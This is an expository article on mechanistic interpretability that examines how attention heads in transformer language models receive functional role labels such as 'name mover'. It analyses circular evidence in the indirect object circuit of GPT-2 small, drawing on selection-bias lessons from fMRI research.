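# Functional role labels in interpretability: specifying a component's role independently of the activations that found it

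## Attention heads, circuits and how a component gets a role label

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers search a network for the components (parts they can study separately) that matter to some behaviour, and they name many of them. A "name mover" in a language model supposedly takes a person's name from earlier in a sentence and makes the model more likely to predict it as the next word. A "duplicate token" component supposedly detects that a word has occurred before. These names are functional role labels, which are short descriptions of what a component does.

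In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. A role label belongs to the second step. They also complain that researchers have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. One way to make this mistake is to use measurements to find a component, name it after what those measurements show, and then cite the same measurements as evidence for the name.

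### What an attention head reads and writes

Most of the well-known labels belong to attention heads, which are components of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which every layer adds to. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect each other only by reading from it and adding to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while feedforward blocks, also called MLPs, work on one position at a time.

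In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head adds this to the stream at position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The weights come from a separate calculation,

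$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q\,(X W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $X$ stacks the streams of all positions up to $i$, $d_h$ is the size of the head, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive shares that sum to one. The query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ together settle where the head attends. The value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ settle what it takes from there and what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves, the query-key part and the output-value part, are separable. A head could attend to a name and write something that has nothing to do with that name. ("Attend", "read", "write" and "copy" are the field's words for these matrix multiplications.)

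At the last position, one more matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts the stream into logits, one unnormalised score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too:

$$\text{logits} = x_n W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{(head output)}\,W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \text{(MLP output)}\,W_U$$

So each head makes its own direct contribution to the score of each possible next word. These contributions are approximate in practice because the equation leaves out the layer norm, a rescaling step.

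### Three ways to score a head

The standard example is the indirect object task, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. They attributed most of this behaviour to a circuit, a set of components that supposedly carry it out together. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, one of which is the name movers.

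To ablate a head, researchers remove its output and measure how much worse the model performs. Wang and colleagues found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced it with its average over a reference set of sentences, built from the same templates but with three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that the head is writing a name, but loses which name it was and the fact that a name occurs twice. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have kept the repetition, so they did not use those. Ablation can understate a head's importance because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, backup heads can take over when researchers ablate the usual ones. In one study they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost contribution.

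Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run instead of deleting it. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-specialists, describes the method as three forward passes over two prompts. The first pass runs a source prompt and stores its activations, the second runs a target prompt, and the third runs the target again with one stored activation pasted in. If the source is the Mary and John sentence, the target could change the second clause to "Mary gave a drink to", making "John" the right answer. If pasting in one head's activation shifts the answer back towards "Mary", that activation carried something that differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the direction of patching matters. Pasting from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the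 behaviour depends on it.

The choice of prompts also limits what a patching experiment can detect. Swapping the two roles, as above, traces information about which name is the indirect object and where it appears. Replacing the repeated "John" with "Alice" breaks the task and tests whether a head responds to the repetition at all. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results are not evidence about behaviour outside the prompts in the experiment. Wang and colleagues mostly used a narrower variant, path patching, which swaps a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the one from that head to the logits, bypassing all other heads.

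Direct logit attribution needs no intervention. It takes one head's term from the sum above and computes how much that term adds to the logit difference. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) defines it as a measure of a component's direct effect on the output. It misses indirect effects, such as those of a duplicate token head, which writes its output at the second "John", several tokens before the prediction. That output can reach the answer only through later heads.

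The logit difference doesn't distinguish a component that raises the correct name's logit from one that lowers the other name's. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by one. On the Mary and John sentence, it lowers the logit of "John", so the logit difference rises by one, just as it would if the component had raised the logit of "Mary" by one. They advise looking at the two logits separately. A researcher who skips that check could easily mistake this component for a name mover.

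### From a high score to a name

In circuit work, a researcher usually chooses a task, writes prompts for it, scores every component, and then names the high scorers according to where they attend on those prompts. Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found that doing so for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head), sharply reduced the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The team hypothesised that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to, called them name movers, and then ran experiments on the copying.

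Readers of a finished paper often cannot tell in what order the guesses and experiments came. Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers seldom report the back-and-forth between the two, instead presenting only the final description.

Automated versions keep the same sequence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system that receives a task, 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, then groups the components and describes what each group does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs its agents to assume no role in advance and to observe, hypothesise and validate before they classify. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead assigns roles by applying three thresholds to attention statistics on the task's own inputs, on the ground that a head's role depends on the inputs. Halving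 or doubling the thresholds changes 7–35% of the labels.

Attention patterns probably deserve less trust than they get in this routine. A pattern shows only the query-key half of a head, while the label "mover" mostly describes the output-value half. Ferrando and colleagues note that attention weights also ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, so a head can attend heavily to a token and take almost nothing from it. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, compared attention patterns with the damage from ablating groups of heads at several points in training, using random groups as a baseline. Some heads mattered before their attention pattern had formed, and some sharp patterns did not correspond to any function.

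### Identity and role

Two sentences about the same head show how much the naming step adds:

- Corrupting head 9.9's direct path to the output lowers the logit difference on the indirect object task.
- Head 9.9 is a name mover.

The website Mechanistic Validity sets out standards of evidence for claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". Its page *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* distinguishes claims about identity, which concern whether a head is among the components that matter, from claims about role, which concern what the head does.

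The first sentence doesn't describe what passes through the head. It would still be true if the head lowered the score of "John" and had no effect on "Mary". The second describes a particular operation, in which the head takes a name from an earlier position and raises that name's score. Because the label is "name mover" rather than "Mary mover", it also covers names that the templates never used and sentences that aren't about giving someone a drink. The second sentence also gives a prediction, which the first does not, for a case nobody has tested yet. If head 9.9 were made to attend to "John" instead, the score of "John" should go up.

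Even strong evidence about which heads matter for a task does not show what role they play in it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ablated a set of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The damage was 1.875 nats (units of log-probability) on clock-time arithmetic and at most 0.486 on any other family of prompts. The heads clearly matter for clock-time arithmetic in particular, but these results are consistent with heads that recognise the request, do the sum or format the answer. Quirke therefore uses the ablation screen only to identify which heads to interpret.

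Mechanistic Validity says the field's most common silent overclaim is moving from a claim about which component matters to a claim about its role. This is a judgement about the literature rather than a measured rate, and Wang and colleagues are not a clean example, since they tested their labels and listed checks they had left out. For a role claim, the website reasonably requires that the weights match the claimed function and that the label yield testable predictions. It also requires that the component not perform the function on non-target inputs, which seems backwards for a name mover, because a head that copies names in every sort of text has a better claim to the label than one that copies them only in 15 templates. The useful version of this requirement, which also appears on the page, is that the head perform this function and not others. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that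 attention heads, like single neurons, can have several unrelated functions, so a label may be accurate on the task's prompts and a poor guide elsewhere.

### Falsifiability, and three kinds of independence

A role claim is falsifiable if an experiment could return a specific result that would count against it. In Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect object circuit, an output-value matrix that does not preferentially copy names would count against the label "name mover". The label "involved in processing names" has no such result, because it would fit heads that copy names, suppress them or mark them as repeated.

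Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability* sets a stricter condition. Researchers must write down the disconfirming result, with a threshold, before they collect data. This combines whether a claim could fail with when somebody wrote down how. The website's case study in effect separates the two, giving the indirect object circuit an implicit pass because its predictions were concrete enough to fail, although nobody had registered them. The case study's use of "falsifiability" seems better.

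The word "independent" also has several meanings. Researchers who report independent support for a label may mean that they used different data, used a different kind of measurement, or stated the claim before seeing the result. A test can easily have just one of these properties.

Wang and colleagues tested their duplicate token heads on sequences of random tokens, which are very different from the sentences about Mary and John used to find them, and saw strong attention to earlier occurrences of the same token. But they again measured the attention pattern, which had suggested the name, so the test did not show what the heads write. Some labels fail even a milder test on fresh samples of the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, labels agree across repeated draws for 77–87% of heads.

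For the name movers, the same team used a different measurement, the copy score. They calculated from the output-value weights whether a head would copy a name if it attended to that name perfectly, so the score does not depend on where the head actually attends. Sharkey and colleagues report that much validation in the field works this way, using one method of description to check another. Two methods can still agree about an unrepresentative set of prompts, so their agreement does not remove the need for other data.

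Stating the claim first guards against a different error, adjusting the label or the pass mark after seeing the results. Bugaud proposes in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, then test it blind on held-out models. This combines stating the claim first with using different data. Stating the claim first achieves very little on its own. A researcher could register a prediction that the heads with the largest direct contributions to the logit difference will make large contributions to it, then run the same calculation on the same prompts. The prediction would be confirmed because the calculation would only reproduce the numbers the researcher used to pick the heads.

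## Why a label read off the selection data is hard to refute

A prediction that only reproduces the selection numbers is an extreme case. Milder versions of this fault have two sources, which need different fixes. The first is noise in the selection data (the prompts and activations that a researcher used to pick out a component). A component with a high score probably had some of the noise in its favour, and reporting that score as evidence for the label counts the noise as support. This is sampling circularity. The second source is the selection criterion, which causes a problem even when there is no noise. If a researcher keeps only the heads that raise the correct name's score, every head on the list will raise it, whatever its role. Offering this property as evidence for the label "name mover" is definitional circularity.

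### The best of 144 heads with no effect

Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has any effect on some task. A researcher scores each head by its average contribution to the logit difference over 50 prompts. On a single prompt, each head's contribution varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. The largest of 144 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.63 on average, so the best head should score about

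$$2.63 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.37.$$

A researcher who tested this head and ignored the other 143 would get a p-value of about 0.01. On 50 new prompts, the head should score about zero.

The same thing happens, less strongly, when some heads do matter. If the heads' true effects also vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.14, the top-scoring head should score about 0.53 on the selection prompts and about half that on fresh ones, because half of the variance in the scores is noise.

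Correcting for the number of heads usually rules out a top-scoring head that has no real effect, but it doesn't remove the exaggeration. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of tests, raises the threshold here to about 0.48. A head with a true effect of 0.2 can pass only if luck adds at least 0.28. That happens about 2% of the time, and when it does, the researcher reports an effect more than twice as large as the real one.

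How much this matters depends on the number of prompts and the size of the search. With 5,000 prompts, the best useless head would score about 0.04, far below the average logit difference of 3.56 on the indirect object task, so luck is a poor explanation for the strongest heads in a circuit like the one for that task. Luck is a better explanation when the component is weak, the researcher has only a few dozen prompts, or the search is very wide. Among 100,000 learned features (directions in activation space that a second model extracts), the best useless candidate would score about 0.62 on 50 prompts.

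### The precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued about this problem at length around 2009. Functional MRI, or fMRI, tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A single image can contain hundreds of thousands of voxels, so researchers often select a region to analyse in more detail. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis of selected data was not independent of the selection. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since many distortions may be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result.

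In one of their demonstrations, people looked at pictures of objects while making one of two kinds of judgement. The team used all the data to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions, and only then divided the data into a training half and a test half for a classifier. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the team kept the test half out of the voxel selection, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, still significantly above chance. The object result was therefore real but inflated, and the task result had no support, although both had looked equally good in the original analysis.

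An interpretability researcher could easily make this mistake. Holding back some prompts for the labelling step doesn't help if the earlier search for important heads used all of them.

Careful statistics during selection don't remove the bias from later tests on the same data. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B in the same data. Although there was no true difference between A and B, the measured difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs. Voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their measured response to A.

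Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed correlations between brain activity and traits such as anxiety. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had chosen voxels because they correlated with the trait and then reported the correlation in those voxels. To illustrate the error, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 financial instruments from the New York Stock Exchange over ten trading days. They averaged the instruments with the strongest correlations and got a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature, which is not evidence of a real relationship.

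Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the published correlations were grossly inflated, but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. The head with a true effect of 0.2 illustrates his point, because the strict threshold guarantees that its published score will be too high. Fresh data give an unbiased estimate in either case, so the disagreement matters less for the remedy.

Vul and colleagues discuss a study of jealousy which reported that activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03). The researchers had chosen the voxel for its correlation in men, so selection had inflated only the men's figure. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced the same contrast. The same problem arises in circuit work when someone selects heads on the indirect object task and then shows that they score higher on those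 prompts than on some other task, which makes the heads look somewhat more specialised than they are.

Sorting components into classes carries a similar risk. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes a population of neurons that shows no overall change after a manipulation. When researchers divide the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, the ones that started low appear to increase, because some of them had only been low by chance.

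A researcher may select and name a component on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat selection as exploration, which produces a specific hypothesis that independent data must then confirm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper that applies lessons from brain imaging to neural networks, exempts exploratory work from its testing requirements. A researcher can therefore look at a few attention patterns and come up with the label "name mover", but it is a mistake to then cite the same data as evidence for that label.

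### From localizers to labels

Neuroscientists also disagreed about functional localizers, a method in which researchers use one comparison to find a region in each person's brain and then examine how that region responds to other conditions (*A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, 2026). *A critique of functional localisers* (Friston and colleagues, 2006) argued that separate localizer scans are often unnecessary and can bias or narrow the picture of what brain regions do. *Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) defended the method. Localizers appeal to researchers largely because a region's position varies slightly between people, so the same coordinates may not pick out the same region in everyone.

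The method also assumes that the localizer scan identifies essentially the same voxels that the main experiment activates. In *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009) tested 45 volunteers twice because variation within one person would violate this assumption and bias the results.

A good localizer study is a reasonable model for testing role labels because it selects a region with one comparison and tests it with another. But the complaint that localizers are narrow also applies to role labels. Researchers who find a region by showing people words can easily end up calling it "the word region", and those who find a head using sentences about giving someone a drink end up calling it a "name mover". Both names describe how the researchers searched at least as much as what they found.

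Interpretability researchers have little excuse for sampling circularity, because most of the practical difficulties of brain imaging do not carry over. Scanning more people is expensive, and splitting a small dataset makes real effects harder to detect, whereas new prompts cost almost nothing. A language model's activations on a given prompt are the same each time, apart from small numerical differences. Head 9.9 is also in the same place on every run, so the variation that worried Duncan and colleagues doesn't arise within one model, though researchers who compare separately trained models still have to find the matching head. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers can intervene in a network however they like and build comparison networks at will.

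Definitional circularity is harder to remove because rerunning the network on more of the same prompts does not reduce it. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) makes a related distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge, and argues that the latter can be just as hard to notice.

### Four labels for one result

Suppose a researcher selects a head because its direct contribution raises the correct name's score. Every sentence in the selection data mentions the recipient first, as the Mary and John sentence does. The researcher calls the head a name mover, generates 10,000 new sentences from the same template, and finds that the head raises the correct name's score again. The effect is real and precisely estimated, but several other roles would have produced the same result.

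Bayes' rule makes the difficulty explicit. For two labels $L_1$ and $L_2$ and some evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(L_1 \mid E)}{P(L_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid L_1)}{P(E \mid L_2)} \times \frac{P(L_1)}{P(L_2)}.$$

If both labels make the 10,000 results equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the researcher should be as undecided as before. To learn anything about the role, they need a prompt for which the labels predict different results. Rival labels describe different roles but predict the same results on the selection data. The table lists four rival labels and, for each prompt, the word whose score the head should raise if that label is correct.

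| Role label | Selection prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Order swapped: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Recipient repeated: "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so Alice gave a drink to" | No names: "When the nurse and the pilot went to the store, the pilot gave a drink to the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies any token it attends to | Mary | Mary | Mary | nurse |
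| Copies names only | Mary | Mary | Mary | no effect |
| Favours the unrepeated name | Mary | Mary | John or Alice | no effect |
| Favours the first name | Mary | John | Mary | no effect |

The predictions for the two copying labels assume that the head attends to the sensible answer, such as "nurse" in the last prompt.

All four labels fit the selection prompt. Swapping the order tests the "first name" label, repeating the recipient tests the "unrepeated name" label, and removing the names separates the two kinds of copying. If the selection data had mixed both orders, the "first name" label would never have been a candidate. The rival labels that remain therefore depend on how varied the selection data were and on which labels anyone thought of, so the list of four may be incomplete.

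Suppose the head has no effect on the nurse and pilot prompt. It may copy only names, or it may be able to copy "nurse" but have attended to a different word. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the hypothesis or an assumption is false.

Researchers can blame a failed prediction on an assumption instead of the label, but this is less damaging here than in most sciences because they can check many of the assumptions directly. For example, they can look at where the head attended on that prompt, or set its attention by hand and try again. The main danger is that a researcher always blames an assumption and keeps adding exceptions to the label, such as "copies any token, except in sentences about occupations". Each exception removes a prediction, and with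 enough of them the label covers only the selection data.

One could also adopt that position deliberately and define a name mover as any head whose direct contribution raises the right name's score on this template. The attention thresholds in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* come close to this. Such a definition isn't circular, because it includes no further claim. Fresh samples are still useful for testing whether a particular head meets the definition on new sentences. But the definition implies nothing about the other three prompts in the table, and the term "name mover" misleadingly suggests that it does.

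Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained about this habit in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers would call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assume what they had to show. He advised them to call it something like "G0034" and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 does any understanding.

Attention heads already have neutral names, their layer and head numbers, and using them makes weak evidence easier to spot. "The name mover raises Mary's score" sounds like a finding about a mechanism. Writing "Head 9.9, which we chose because it raises Mary's score, raises Mary's score" makes it clear that the claim only repeats the reason for choosing the head.

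Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. By that standard, a label that is true by definition isn't an explanation, although it may be convenient for indexing heads. They have also proposed criteria for choosing between explanations that fit the same data, including simplicity. Simplicity is a sensible guide to which label to test first, but it can't replace the test. "Copies any token it attends to" is arguably simpler than "copies names only", but we can't infer from this whether the head will copy "nurse".

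### When several explanations fit perfectly

Rival labels can remain even after a complete test of the behaviour, so poorly chosen prompts are not their only source. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

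The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 ways each to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron consistently with its activations. These assignments are simple role labels, since the neurons and activations stay the same and only the roles differ. New inputs could not have reduced the number much, because XOR has only four possible inputs, varied here only by a small amount of added noise.

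Interventions did not single out one algorithm either. The team looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms for XOR. A match was perfect if swapping the neurons' activations between inputs always changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that began from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

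These figures probably overstate the problem for attention heads in language models. The networks had much more capacity than their very simple tasks needed, while a language model has an enormous range of inputs on which rival labels could make different predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for large models, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why. The experiment still refutes the general assumption that a perfect fit to behaviour leaves only one explanation.

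They also ask whether it matters. A pragmatist could say that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control the model, and that two different explanations can both do this. That seems right for labels that imply the same behaviour on every prompt and intervention anyone cares about, but the four labels in the table imply different behaviour. If the head copies only names, someone who uses "copies any token" to predict the model's behaviour on a sentence about nurses will be wrong, so even a pragmatist has a reason to find out which label is correct.

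*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same group, gives a small example of the problem. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Setting either part to 0 leaves the behaviour intact, because the other is enough. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ therefore all reproduce the network perfectly. A preference for small circuits eliminates only $\{A, B\}$, which is the correct answer, and gives no basis for choosing between the other two because they are symmetric.

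A different kind of intervention distinguishes the candidates. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, which leaves only $\{A, B\}$. When at least one candidate is exactly right, adding a new kind of test can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. The same holds for the prompts in the table. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which tests will distinguish the candidates.

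The paper separates problems that researchers often group together as "fragility". Sampling circularity falls under what the paper calls estimation error, which more data and better statistics can reduce. Rival labels are a case of non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper also describes a mismatch between measurement and claim, as when someone can read a concept from a network's activations and concludes that the network computes it. Concluding that a component "moves names" because it "raises the right name's score" is the same kind of mismatch.

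*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some voxels appeared to respond because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. The equivalent check in interpretability is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights. The paper did this for probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, identified the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model.

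Labels for heads should get the same check, but it only shows whether a head's score is higher than the method would find in a network that has learned nothing. A head that favours the first name would pass as easily as one that copies names.

Strict tests of circuits have the same limitation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses formal hypothesis tests to check whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Of six circuits from the literature, those built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. These tests are much more demanding than requiring a high score on a few prompts, but none of them uses the role labels, so changing head 9.9's label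 from "copies names" to "favours the first name" would not change any result.

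## How the heads of the indirect object circuit got their names

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentence in three steps. It identifies the names so far (Mary, John, John), discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Duplicate token heads work at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Subject-inhibition heads pass this signal on to the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy her name into the prediction. ("Subject" refers to John, the subject of the second clause.)

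Four more classes complete the circuit. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition in a second way, negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers supposedly take over when researchers ablate the ordinary ones. The full paper lists 26 heads, but Wang and colleagues count 28 in the conference abstract.

The team worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. Each of their 15 templates had two versions, with the recipient named first or second. This rules out the rival label "favours the first name" from the start, because such a head would hurt as often as it helped.

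### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching lets a change in one head spread through every later head, so it can't show whether the head affects the output directly. The team devised path patching to separate these routes. It needs an original sentence and an altered version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". To measure the route from one head, the sender, to some later point, the receiver, they ran the model four times:

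1. Run the altered sentence and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence and store every head's output.
3. Run the original again, holding every head at its original output except the sender, which gets its output from the altered sentence. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.

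The route matters if the logit difference in the fourth run is much lower than normal. Because the third run holds the other heads' outputs fixed, the sender's change can't travel through them, though it can travel through MLPs. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of another head, or it can be the end of the residual stream, in which case the result is the sender's direct effect on the output. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

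When the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the result is close to direct logit attribution. Write $c(x)$ for the sender's direct contribution to the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" on sentence $x$. Ignoring the MLPs and the layer norm,

$$\text{drop in logit difference} \approx c(x_{\text{original}}) - c(x_{\text{altered}}).$$

The altered sentence contains neither name, so the last term should average out near zero over many random names. Selecting heads by this drop therefore amounts to selecting heads with a large direct contribution. Citing that contribution as evidence for the label "name mover" would be circular, because the heads were selected for having it.

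### Name movers and negative name movers

The search for direct effects on the output found the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that sharply raised the logit difference when patched. Selection guarantees only that the name movers favour "Mary" over "John" on these sentences, not that they attend to "Mary", that their output depends on where they attend, or that they would copy any other name.

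The team first compared, over 500 samples, how much attention a head gives to a name with how far its output points towards that name, and found a correlation above 0.81. Measuring "Mary" and "John" separately was sensible because it can expose a head that only lowers the score of "John". But if the figure pools the two names, it is weaker evidence than it looks. A head that always attends to "Mary" and always raises the score of "Mary" would produce a high correlation even if changes in its attention between sentences were unrelated to changes in its output.

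The copy score, which comes from the weights, is a better check on copying. Wang and colleagues report a third result in an appendix about induction heads. They generated sequences of 100 random tokens, repeated each sequence, and measured how much every head contributed to predicting the next token. Most of the regular, negative and backup name movers contributed, though the negative ones made the right token less likely. This check used completely different inputs and measured output rather than attention. It also suggests that "name mover" is too narrow, since heads that help to repeat random tokens do not copy only names. However, they report the result for the three classes together and conclude only that the heads do something beyond this task.

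The word "negative" in "negative name mover" only restates the result used to select these heads. The rest of the label has the same kind of support as before, including a reversed copy score. The team speculated that these heads help the model avoid confident mistakes, and later work describes head 10.7 more broadly as suppressing whatever token the model is currently predicting.

### Subject-inhibition heads

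The team next searched for heads that feed the name movers' queries and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the team patched all four routes at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the team named these four the S-Inhibition heads.

The name follows almost directly from the search. Queries only affect where a head attends, so if patching a route into the name movers' queries lowers the logit difference, the name movers must be attending differently. Since they copy what they attend to, they are probably attending less to "Mary" and more to "John". The attention measurement was consistent with this, but a different result was already unlikely.

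It also doesn't rule out a rival label, "promotes attention to the unrepeated name". Attention weights sum to one, so extra attention on "Mary" must reduce attention elsewhere, probably on "John". Comparing the attention scores before the softmax could show whether the score for "John" falls or the score for "Mary" rises.

The team did much better at determining what these heads write. They took the four heads' outputs from altered sentences and pasted them into the original run. The altered sentences differed from the original in which name was the subject, where the subject was first mentioned, or both. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

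| Name of the subject in the pasted outputs | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Exchanged with the recipient | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, while $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the exchanged name. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The heads therefore send information about both position and identity, and position has more than twice the effect. This did not follow from the selection rule, because a head that influenced the name movers by identity alone could also have passed the search.

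The experiment can't distinguish inhibition from promotion, because inverting the positions moves both names at once. The source of the information favours inhibition. On average, the four heads give 0.51 of their attention to the second "John", and the heads that supply them with position information attend back towards the first "John", not towards "Mary".

The bottom right cell is also a good test of the name movers. If they copy whatever they attend to, making them attend to "John" should make "John" more likely. With both signals inverted, the name movers attended to the first "John", and the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". However, the team measured the name movers' attention and the whole model's output, but not what head 9.9 itself wrote. The backup and negative heads could have responded to the same pasted signals.

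### The early heads, on sentences and on random tokens

A single search found four heads that supply the subject-inhibition heads' values, and the team separated them by attention pattern alone. At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", so the team named them duplicate token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the word after the first "John", which is the known pattern of an induction head.

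An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, then at the next A it attends to B and raises B's score. It finds B using information about A that a previous token head has already written into the residual stream at B. Elhage and colleagues had described this mechanism in 2021, so the label implied that a head attending to the previous token should be feeding the induction heads' keys at "went". The team searched for heads that had an effect through those keys and found 4.11 and 2.2, which both attend mainly to the previous token. The prediction could have failed, because a head can affect the keys without attending to the previous token.

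The repeated random sequences gave the attention patterns of all these heads a test on new inputs:

- Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest previous token scores of all 144 heads. The score is the average attention from each token to the one before it.
- Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three for attention from a token to its earlier occurrence.
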